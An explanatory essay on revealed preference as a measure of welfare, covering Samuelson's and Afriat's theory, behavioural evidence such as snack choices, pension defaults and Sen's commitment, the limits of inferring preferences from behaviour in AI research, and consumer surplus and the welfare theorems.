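# Revealed preference as a proxy for human welfare in markets, recommender systems and voting

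## What does it mean to say that choices reveal what people want?

In economics, revealed preference means inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, economists call the first basket "revealed preferred" to the second. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on observable behaviour. Others have since applied the same reasoning well beyond demand theory. Companies that run online feeds treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want, and commentators treat election results as evidence of what citizens want. People who reason this way usually also conclude, often without noticing, that people are better off when they get what they choose. Samuelson's theory does not support this conclusion, and he said so at the time.

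### Samuelson's proposal

From the 1870s economists explained purchases by utility, meaning the amount of satisfaction a good gave its buyer. In what the historian of economics D. Wade Hands calls the simplified standard story, psychology entered the theory of the consumer at that point and left in the late 1930s. Nobody could measure this satisfaction, but in 1934 Hicks and Allen, two economists in London, argued that nobody needed to, because behaviour shows only the order in which a person ranks things. Whether we number five successively better baskets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, we predict the same purchases. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because the numbers show how a person ranks the baskets but not how much better one is than another.

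Samuelson thought the repair had not fixed the fault. The sceptics doubted that introspection could tell an economist how much satisfaction a good gives. He opened his 1938 paper, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, by asking why they should then trust it to show how much of one good a person would swap for a little more of another. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he described the older theory's defence as circular. Its defenders said that people act to maximise their utility, but when asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. He remarked that this amounts to "people do what they do" once the word "utility" is removed.

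Samuelson wanted a claim that data could refute. By his own account, the idea came to him while arguing with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler, who objected to the shape Samuelson had assumed for indifference curves (lines joining baskets that a person ranks equally). Samuelson replied that if the curves bent the other way, the price indices in Haberler's doctoral thesis were no good. On reflection, he saw from his own reply that two observations of prices and purchases could be enough to show that a shopper was not maximising anything.

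Economists use the weak axiom of revealed preference to test whether a person's choices are consistent. A person who chooses basket X when they could have afforded basket Y fails the test if, on another occasion, they choose Y when they could have afforded X.

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and apples. In the first week, a loaf costs 2 and a bag of apples costs 1, and the shopper buys four loaves and two bags. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two loaves and four bags.

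| | Cost of 4 loaves, 2 bags | Cost of 2 loaves, 4 bags | What the shopper bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: loaf 2, bag 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 loaves, 2 bags |
| Week 2: loaf 1, bag 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 loaves, 4 bags |

In the first week, the shopper spent 10 on one basket when the other would have cost 8, which implies that they preferred the first. By the same reasoning, their purchase in the second week implies that they preferred the other basket. No single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases, at least if the shopper always prefers more food to less.

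Now suppose the shopper buys more of whatever is cheap, taking two loaves and six bags in the first week and six loaves and two bags in the second. Each purchase again costs 10, but the basket from the other week would have cost 14. The shopper never turned down either basket in favour of the other, so the purchases cannot conflict.

The shopper's choices can conflict without the shopper being confused. Perhaps guests came in the second week, or the shopper stopped liking bread. The axiom treats the two weeks as evidence about one fixed ranking, but if tastes changed in between, each purchase may have been sensible at the time. An economist who finds a violation learns that no *stable* ranking fits the choices, but not why.

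### What Afriat added

The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time, so with three or more goods a shopper can satisfy it and still choose in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Samuelson suspected that ruling out longer circles would solve this problem, but he couldn't prove it even with help from leading mathematicians, and he left the conjecture out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. Both men assumed, though, that the economist knows what the shopper would buy at every possible set of prices, which no one ever does. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Sydney Afriat took up the realistic case, a finite list of purchases, in 1967.

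By Afriat's theorem, if such a list contains no circle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought, then some utility function exists that the shopper could have been maximising all along. Otherwise, no such function exists. People who maximise utility obviously avoid such circles. It is more surprising that avoiding them is enough, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) stress in their survey, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The theorem assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, every list would be consistent with maximising utility, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

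For example, we can score every basket the second shopper above could buy by the smaller of 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, where *a* is the number of loaves and *b* is the number of bags of apples. Both of the shopper's purchases score 10, and no basket within the budget in either week scores higher, so the shopper behaves exactly like someone maximising that score. For the shopper with the conflicting purchases, no score that rises with more food fits both weeks.

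But other scores fit the second shopper's purchases equally well. If we add 1 to 2*a* + *b* before taking the smaller of the two expressions, one basket wins by 11 to 10. If we add it to *a* + 2*b* instead, the other wins by the same margin. The same two purchases are therefore compatible with preferring the apple-heavy basket, preferring the bread-heavy one or not caring which. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* states that a finite set of choices can be perfectly consistent and still leave the ranking behind them undetermined. More observations narrow the possibilities but rarely leave only one.

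### Consistency and benefit

Economists say that a shopper who passes Afriat's test "maximises utility", a phrase that is easily misunderstood. It means only that the purchases fit some ranking. A heavy smoker who cuts down a little each time the price of cigarettes goes up will probably pass, while someone who eats well but shops on impulse may fail. The test uses no information about how either person's life is going.

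Near the end of his 1938 paper, Samuelson warned that nothing in it bore on welfare economics, except in showing that the traditional theory had treated two distinct subjects as one. To conclude from a shopper's purchases that the shopper is better off, we must also assume that getting more of what people rank higher is good for them, which no list of purchases can establish.

There is some dispute about how far Samuelson meant to go towards a science of behaviour without mental states. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and calls the popular picture of him as a young man trying to abolish the concept misleading. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that the label covers theories that differ sharply from one another. An appeal to "revealed preference" to justify a policy or product is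 therefore incomplete unless the person making it says which version they mean. Even then, none of the results described so far would support a claim about welfare.

### From a choice to a judgement about welfare

Concluding from people's behaviour that they are well served requires three inferences: from a person's choices to their preferences, from those preferences to their own welfare, and from many people's signals to overall welfare.

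To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to know what else was on offer and assume that the chooser noticed it. The list of options can also change the choice. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) retells an old example about a restaurant. Offered chicken or steak tartare, a diner picks the chicken. Offered chicken, steak tartare or frogs' legs, the same diner picks the steak tartare. These choices break the weak axiom, but they are reasonable, because frogs' legs on the menu suggest that the kitchen can be trusted with raw beef. An observer who saw the diner choose from only one of the menus would infer a ranking of chicken and steak tartare that the diner's choice from the other menu contradicts.

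Whether we can infer a person's welfare from their preferences depends on what welfare is and on why they chose as they did. Amartya Sen's best-known objection to this inference is that people sometimes choose out of duty or commitment, against their own interest.

Numbers inferred from choices show only how each person ranks the options, so adding them across people doesn't give a meaningful total. Suppose Ann prefers a park to a car park and Ben prefers the car park. If we give each person's favourite 2 points and the alternative 1, the options tie at 3 points each. If we instead give Ann's favourite 10 points, the park wins. Yet by Hicks and Allen's argument, the new numbers describe her behaviour just as well as the old ones, because her ranking hasn't changed. A total therefore requires a common unit from outside the choices. Markets use money, online platforms count clicks or minutes,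 and elections give each voter one vote. Choosing a unit means deciding how much each person's wants count, and people's choices can't settle that decision.

People draw all three inferences from purchases, clicks and ballots. When someone buys a coffee for 4 dollars, an economist concludes that she wanted it more than anything else the money would have bought, and assumes she is better off for having it. The economist then adds her gain in dollars to everyone else's to get consumer surplus. When a user opens one of several videos, the company running the recommender system (the software that selects and orders items for each user) concludes that he wanted that one most, assumes it served him well, and adds his click to millions of others to measure engagement. When a voter marks one name on a ballot, those who report the result conclude that she wants that candidate over the rest, presume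 she would do better under that candidate, and call the winner the people's choice.

Joe Edelman (2021), who writes on the design of social technology, observed in a draft essay that people add up purchases, clicks, views and votes in the same way, then say that whatever has the highest count serves the public most. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) find that the dominant account in the research literature describes recommender systems as estimating users' preferences in order to recommend good items. On this account, how well off users are is measured by how well their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck do not think this account gives the systems a coherent justification.

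### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what makes a life go well into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, so a choice is good for a person to the extent that it improves their experience. Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, whether or not any particular feeling follows, and many of them count only the wants a person would have with good information and time to reflect. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if that person doesn't want them. If a man watches short videos until two in the morning, a hedonist would ask how he felt during those hours and the next day. A desire theorist would ask whether he wanted the videos more than the sleep, and perhaps whether he would still say so the next morning.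 An objective-list theorist could count the lost sleep as bad for him even if he didn't regret it.

Desire theory links preference to welfare most directly, which may be part of its appeal to economists, though they have not always noticed that they were relying on it. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), complained that some of his colleagues used the word "utility" interchangeably for how much people desire a thing and for how much satisfaction it brings them. Desire and satisfaction can differ because people mistakenly desire things that then disappoint them. Pigou, following the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, held that even without such mistakes, how strongly people desire a pleasure does not exactly measure how great the pleasure is. If he was right, even a perfect record of what people desire would be an imperfect record of what satisfies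 them. The gap between desire and welfare is wider still on an objective-list theory, under which a person can want the wrong things even when they correctly predict how those things will make them feel.

### Why people use choices anyway

Despite all this, choice has remained the standard measure. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (also 2021), Edelman argues that this is because revealed preferences are a simple, universally applicable, robust and high-resolution source of information, and any rival would have to match them. His argument is persuasive partly because he wants to replace revealed preferences with a ranking built on people's values.

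Part of the appeal of using choices as evidence of what people want is convenience. A shop's till or a platform's server records choices in the course of business, down to the item and the minute, so nobody has to design a questionnaire. The records also include people who would never answer one. But their coverage is uneven. Sales figures leave out people with no money, however badly they need the goods, and election counts leave out people who don't vote.

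Choices are also harder to fake than answers. A man can tell an interviewer that he loves opera without spending anything, but to fake that taste in his purchases he has to buy tickets. This is a good reason to prefer sales figures to stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. It applies poorly to clicks and votes. A click takes about a second, and a single ballot almost never changes who wins, so people stand to lose little by clicking or voting in a careless or misleading way.

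The remaining argument is political. A government or company that goes by people's choices does not need an official view of the good life, and so has less opportunity to impose one. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson said that giving people what they want is especially important in an affluent society where dissident groups feel called to live in their own way. Someone can accept this argument and still doubt that choices measure welfare at all well, because it requires only that people are, on the whole, better at deciding what is good for themselves than officials or the engineers of a feed would be.

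## Why might a person choose what is not good for them?

People can choose badly even when they are better judges of their own good than any official. They can also choose carefully but aim at something other than their own good. Critics of revealed preference have described both. Sometimes a person picks something they do not want, so an observer who infers their preference from the choice gets it wrong. At other times the observer infers the preference correctly, but satisfying it does the person no good.

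### Mistaken beliefs

Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have gone on living with her, but nobody concludes that he preferred death. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses this example to show that an observer can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about what the chooser believed. Shoppers often make less serious mistakes of this kind, for instance when they buy a "light" yoghurt without knowing how much sugar is in it.

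A buyer can also know exactly what a thing is and still misjudge what having it will be like. According to *Ecological Engineering*, a paper on reshaping our surroundings to suit our goals, people forecast their own happiness poorly because they know too little about hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to changes in one's life. In the paper's example, people's choices suggest that they value income very highly, but the link between income and happiness is weaker than they seem to think, and it exists partly because happy people go on to earn more. Later evidence counts against the paper's stronger claim that extra income has little effect once people can meet their basic needs. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reported in 2023 that for most people happiness keeps rising with income far beyond that point.

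Defenders of choice usually reply that people learn. Someone who buys a bad sandwich goes elsewhere the next day, so after a few weeks their lunches are decent evidence of what they like. This argument is much weaker for pensions, degrees and marriages, which most people choose only once or twice.

### Fruit next week, chocolate now

Even a well-informed person may want different things at different times. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment on 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. The researchers offered each person a free snack, to be delivered in a week, and asked which one they would want then: an apple, a banana, crisps, coated nuts, a Mars bar or a Snickers. A week later they returned, pretended to have no record of the answers, and asked each person what they would like now.

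They also varied hunger by having people make each of the two choices either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, which gave four groups of 50.

| Hunger at first choice, then at second | Chose fruit a week ahead | Fruit choosers who switched to junk food | Junk food choosers who switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full, hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry, full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
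| Full, full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Across the four groups, about 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to junk food, and about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had merely been fickle, similar numbers would have switched each way.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the pattern with a model in which people give extra weight to the present. A person values a stream of benefits at *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …), where *u*₀ is the benefit now, δ is ordinary patience, and β is a number below 1 that shrinks every later benefit. Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 1, and fruit brings a benefit of 25 now and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 now and 100 later. If the person is choosing what to eat now, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so they take the chocolate. If they are choosing a week ahead, all the benefits are in the future and β halves them all. Fruit is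 then worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, so they plan to have fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen doubt that people simply failed to foresee what they would want. Those who were hungry both when they ordered and when they got their snack could have predicted their later appetite from how they felt when ordering, yet most of the few who ordered fruit switched to junk food. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. But some people did mispredict what they would want. Among people who would get their snack just after lunch, 26% ordered junk food if they were full when they ordered and 44% if they were hungry, although being hungry one afternoon is no reason to want crisps after lunch a week later.

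The experiment establishes that, for many of these people, either one of the two choices did not match what they wanted on the whole or they had no settled preference. If the chocolate was the mistake, it carries an internality, meaning a harm that people do to themselves and fail to take into account, and some economists would tax it. But people may order fruit for next week because doing so requires no immediate sacrifice and makes a good impression on a stranger, and some people enjoy chocolate, know what it does to them, and are right to eat it. Some economists model a person who makes both choices as two selves with different tastes, but an observer who has only the choices still has to decide which self to serve.

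### Defaults and framing

Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k), a pension plan into which employees pay part of their salary. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its plan. Instead, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and by default put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Employees could still join, leave or pick another rate or fund, so their options were the same as before.

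Fifteen months later, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among new employees and by 11 points across the whole company, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues. Many of the new participants kept the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that few employees had picked when they had to choose for themselves. An economist who looked only at the old system would have inferred that many new employees preferred cash in hand to a pension, while one who looked only at the new system would have inferred the opposite about very similar people.

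Madrian and Shea attribute the result to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. Following what looks like advice is sensible when one knows little about pensions. Inertia is not always foolish either, since someone who saves too little at 25 can save more at 35. On that reading, staying with the default reveals hardly any preference, and anyone who treats it as a considered decision is mistaken.

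The effect also shrinks over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine such policy changes. Employees often left their firms, many of those who left withdrew their savings, and many employees opted out of automatic increases. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. People do not keep their employer's default forever, which gives some support to those who trust individual choice, but they may not end up where they would want to be. Cashing out a pension on changing jobs may be just as thoughtless as never opening the enrolment letter. About 40% of private-sector workers in the US now participate in savings plans with automatic enrolment, according to *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

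An irrelevant number can change what people will pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various goods at that price, and then name the most they would pay for each. Students with high digits offered considerably more. The students still ranked the goods sensibly, offering more for better wine than for worse. They could therefore have passed a consistency test even though a random number had raised or lowered all their offers.

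### Duty and commitment

The people in Amartya Sen's examples do not choose by mistake. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma to argue against inferring preference from choice. In the usual story, the police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years. If both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 20. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so two prisoners who care only about their own sentences both confess and serve 10 years instead of 2.

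Now suppose that both prisoners follow a rule against informing. They stay silent and serve 2 years each. An observer who infers preferences from choices would have to conclude that each prisoner prefers serving 2 years to going free when the other stays silent, though neither does. By acting as if they had different preferences, both get an outcome they actually prefer to the one they would have got by acting on their real preferences. A group can therefore gain from a norm that makes its members' behaviour a worse guide to what each of them wants.

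In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguishes two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy. If the news leaves you feeling no worse off but you act because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment. Sympathy poses little problem for revealed preference, because a sympathetic person who helps is also doing what is good for them. But a person acting from commitment knowingly picks an option that is worse for them, so their choice is not evidence of what is good for them.

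Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, so the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has no grounds for complaint. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should. Peacock, who reads the boy as following a norm, discusses the economist Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that the example illustrates commitment at all.

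Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes Sen's view that people often keep a commitment because they think they ought to, and value it beyond any satisfaction it brings. An economist could argue that doing one's duty is itself satisfying, so a boy who takes the smaller apple out of good manners is still maximising his utility. Sen also objected to what he called definitional egoism, under which even a saint counts as self-interested because "utility" means whatever a person's choices maximise. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" to have no use for the distinctions between their interests, welfare, moral views and actual behaviour, and complained that economists use one ranking to represent all four.

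The act of choosing can itself change what people pick. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, a recent economics paper, describes a hypothetical person, Norma, who must divide some money between herself and someone else. She wants all of it but would feel responsible for taking it, so she splits it equally. A planner who copied her choice would give her half, though she would be happier if the planner gave her everything. Offering Norma the option of letting a third party give her all the money doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for choosing that too, so her choices alone will never reveal the outcome she prefers.

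### Poor options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable, discusses adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. Elster distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, and doesn't recognize that he stopped because they were out of reach.

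Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. The men earned more and, unlike her, could hope for promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of their situation as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with, after which they demanded better.

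In such cases an observer may correctly identify what a person prefers but wrongly conclude that she is doing well. On a hedonist view, adaptation might make her better off, since she suffers less from what she lacks. Nussbaum rejects that conclusion and judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. A desire theorist can also avoid it by counting only considered preferences, meaning what a person would want with good information, a fair range of options and time to reflect.

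But everyone's wants adapt. Someone who gives up on becoming a concert pianist at 30 and comes to love teaching has not been harmed. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a woman does not want anything better or wants it badly but has decided that asking is dangerous. If she is silent because she thinks asking is dangerous, officials who treat her silence as a defect in her preferences both misread and insult her. The Andhra Pradesh case is more persuasive because the women themselves changed their minds once they knew more.

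People can also choose the best of several bad options. A man who hands his wallet to a robber reveals that he prefers losing it to being shot, but the robbery still harms him. Similarly, though less starkly, a worker may take a dangerous job because the alternative is no wage. Defenders of choice point out that banning the job would take away her best option, and her choice is strong evidence that it was her best option. But an employer can't cite her choice as proof that the job is a good one, because it shows only that she preferred the job to the available alternatives.

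### How often choices match expected happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tried to measure how often people would choose something other than what they expect to make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. Each person read about one or more choices between two options. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for 6. Most people said both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied, but some answered only one of these questions.

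The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement varied a good deal with the choice and the sample.

| Options | Who answered | Answers agreed | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | National sample | 92% | 7% expected sleep to make them happier but chose pay |
| More sleep or more pay | Denver patients | 87% | 12%, the same way |
| More sleep or more pay | Students | 76% | 23%, the same way |
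| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | No clear direction |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% expected the interest to make them happier but chose the career |

The percentages exclude students who answered that neither option would make them happier. Benjamin and colleagues included the apple and the orange as a check on their method, since hardly anyone has a reason to pick a fruit they expect to enjoy less.

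In all seven scenarios where people chose between money and something else, such as friends, free time or a shorter commute, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. Purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status also helped explain choices that expected happiness did not. Still, people's own expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any of these factors.

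All the choices were hypothetical, and some people may have given matching answers just to seem consistent. By design, the survey also didn't test whether people's expectations were correct. Someone who chooses the big salary and wrongly expects it to make them happy counts as a match. So the 83% measures how often people choose what they expect to make them happier, not how often those choices turn out well.

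Whether the other 17% are failures depends on what welfare is. A hedonist would say that a student who chooses the practical career over the happier one makes herself worse off, unless she is wrong about which would make her happier. A desire theorist may say that she wanted something besides happiness and got it. The four economists later asked a similar question about medical students choosing where to train, a real decision with years of consequences. *Happiness Isn't Everything*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about that work, reports that people often knowingly give up the most pleasant option for other things they care about.

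### Telling wants from errors

Suppose someone takes crisps every time a colleague offers her crisps or an apple. She may like crisps and be choosing well, or she may be choosing badly because she would rather not eat them. Both explanations fit all her past choices and, if fully spelled out, predict the same future ones, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research in which a program tries to infer what people want by observing them. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour,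 *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

Any behaviour is consistent with any set of wants, because the planner, the process that turns a person's wants into actions, could ignore the wants and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Without some assumption about how well people choose, a person who eats crisps might therefore want anything at all. A machine that guesses her wants and acts for her can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the largest possible one.

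Scientists often meet this sort of problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually deal with it by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that fails here. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd accounts of the crisp-eater are about as short as any account can be:

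- She wants nothing, and takes crisps out of blind habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails every time.

Any sensible account of what a person wants and how she pursues it can be reversed, so that she wants the opposite of everything and acts against those wants. Both accounts predict the same behavior and are nearly the same length, so we can't distinguish her wants from their exact opposite by choosing the simplest account.

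The sensible account of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include many facts about human bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but do not prove it. The rest of their result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is short. Neither gap does much to help someone infer preferences from behaviour alone.

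Yet people distinguish mistakes from preferences every day. When a friend reaches for a cigarette the week after quitting, we conclude, usually correctly, that he has slipped. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. Several such assumptions could settle whether the crisp-eater is acting on a preference or making a mistake.

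The simplest explanation is that people mostly choose what is good for them but make random errors. In a common version of this model, the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so an option worth one unit more than its only alternative is chosen about 73% of the time. But the model treats systematic mistakes as preferences. In Amsterdam, 200 people chose about as much fruit as junk food when ordering a week ahead, but about 166 of them took junk food when choosing on the spot. If we treat them as one person and apply the model, the advance orders imply that this person is indifferent between the two, while the immediate choices imply a strong preference for junk food.

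A researcher could instead assume a particular bias in advance, such as overweighting the present, and then estimate its size. Other options are to trust what people say about their own lapses, or to count only choices made in favourable conditions. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have built a theory of welfare on the last of these approaches.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand beats everything except one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob is betting as if he has them. She calls. She may want to win money and be calculating the odds from the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be judging his hand from his confidence. Her call fits these opposite aims, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she was attending to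 the cards or to Bob. Even then, they would have to make an assumption about what the steps in her reasoning mean.

### The defence of choice

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) would consider much of this argument irrelevant. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, they argue that economists study choices and the institutions that result from them. They treat a utility function as a summary of choices rather than a description of anyone's brain or happiness, so a psychologist's finding that people feel miserable after choosing does not refute it. When economists call a policy good for someone, Gul and Pesendorfer take them to mean that the person would choose it. They think improving people's wants is a job for therapists rather than economists.

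This defence of economics as a science of behaviour has some merit. A tax office can estimate how much less people will smoke after a price rise without knowing whether they enjoy smoking. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2006), agreed that findings in one field can't contradict another field that studies something entirely different, but objected that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to winning the argument by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economic theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal, so economists already rely on other evidence. And if the defence takes "better for her" to mean only "what she would choose", nobody can offer her choices as evidence that her life is going well.

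The game theorist Ken Binmore makes a similar argument about the prisoner's dilemma. In his view, the numbers in a game should already reflect what the players would choose, whatever their motives. If two prisoners stay silent, we wrote down the wrong numbers and they were playing some other game. Rational players in a real prisoner's dilemma therefore confess by definition, as Binmore readily accepts. This answers the charge that silent prisoners are irrational. It does not answer Sen's objection about welfare, because numbers that include the prisoners' sense of duty no longer measure how well things go for them.

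Hausman offers a more modest defence of using choice to judge welfare. He treats people's preferences as evidence of what benefits them, rather than as what makes their lives go well. The evidence is good, often better than anyone else's opinion, when people are choosing for their own benefit and know enough to judge what will benefit them. A regular customer buying lunch usually meets both conditions. A new employee who has never read the pension leaflet does not know enough, and a prisoner who stays silent on principle is not choosing for their own benefit. Jayamma is harder to place, since she may have known her situation well and done her best in it. To find out whether the conditions hold, an economist has to learn what people knew and what they were trying to do, which usually means asking them.

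## How do markets turn purchases into a measure of welfare?

To measure how much good a market or public project does, economists calculate a sum of money from prices and quantities. They rarely ask buyers what they knew or what they were trying to do.

### From a purchase to a sum of money

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. One purchase shows only that the buyer would pay at least the price, so economists look at how many people buy at different prices. Suppose five households each want one heater and would pay at most 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20.

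| Price | Heaters sold | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 70 | 2 | 40 |
| 50 | 3 | 90 |
| 30 | 4 | 160 |
| 10 | 5 | 250 |

The first two columns are a demand curve in table form. The third is consumer surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price, summed over buyers. At a price of 50, the three buyers gain 50, 30 and 10, for a total of 90. An economist can estimate the surplus from the first two columns alone. For instance, one more household buys at 70 than at 90, so the most that household would pay is probably about 80.

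In practice, economists don't see the same households face five prices on the same day, so they compare different months or towns. They must either assume that tastes, incomes and other prices were the same in each or correct for the differences. For example, a shop that cuts the price of heaters every spring will sell few at the low price, and an analyst who ignores the season might conclude that people want heaters less when they are cheap.

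Cost-benefit analysis applies the same arithmetic to public decisions. Suppose a new road would make heaters cheaper to deliver, lowering their price from 50 to 30. Three households would save 20 each, and a fourth would buy a heater and gain 10, so consumer surplus would rise by 70. If the road costs taxpayers 60, the analyst recommends building it.

Even for one person, a change can have more than one money value. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes two measures that the economist John Hicks defined. Compensating variation is the most a person could give up after a change and still be as well off as before it. Equivalent variation is the least they would accept to go without the change. The two are usually close for small purchases, but a family that can pay at most 60 for a heater might not accept 90 to go without one for the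 winter.

### The first welfare theorem

The case for leaving people to trade freely rests partly on the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, once competitive markets have settled, no rearrangement of goods would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient.

The proof uses revealed preference. Suppose some other arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than her income, because otherwise she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as they spent, because otherwise they could have bought those goods and had money left for something extra. The new arrangement would therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But those incomes add up to the value of everything the economy produces, and profit-seeking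 firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new arrangement.

The theorem requires that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, that everyone knows what they are buying, and that a market exists for everything people care about. Nobody's activity may affect anyone else except through prices, and everyone must always want a little more of something. Real markets never meet all these conditions. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, even a government that knows no more than the traders can usually find a change that benefits some people and harms no one. Hicks pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) that producers decide how much to make based on the prices they expect, so bad forecasts can make the result inefficient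 even under perfect competition.

Pareto efficiency is also a low standard. Hicks noted that indefinitely many arrangements meet it, each with a different distribution of wealth. An arrangement in which one person owns everything and wants to keep it is efficient, because feeding anyone else would mean taking something from the owner. "Better off" in the theorem means only that a person has something they would choose over what they had, so a market can be efficient even when it supplies things people choose by mistake.

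### Winners who could pay the losers

Almost no public decision benefits some people without harming others. As Hicks observed, an ordinary change in economic policy changes prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. In 1939, he and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test: a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but left landowners poorer. He thought economists could approve of the repeal and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the landowners.

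The road passes this test because the heater buyers could give the taxpayers 60 and keep 10. A positive total in a cost-benefit analysis means roughly that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain.

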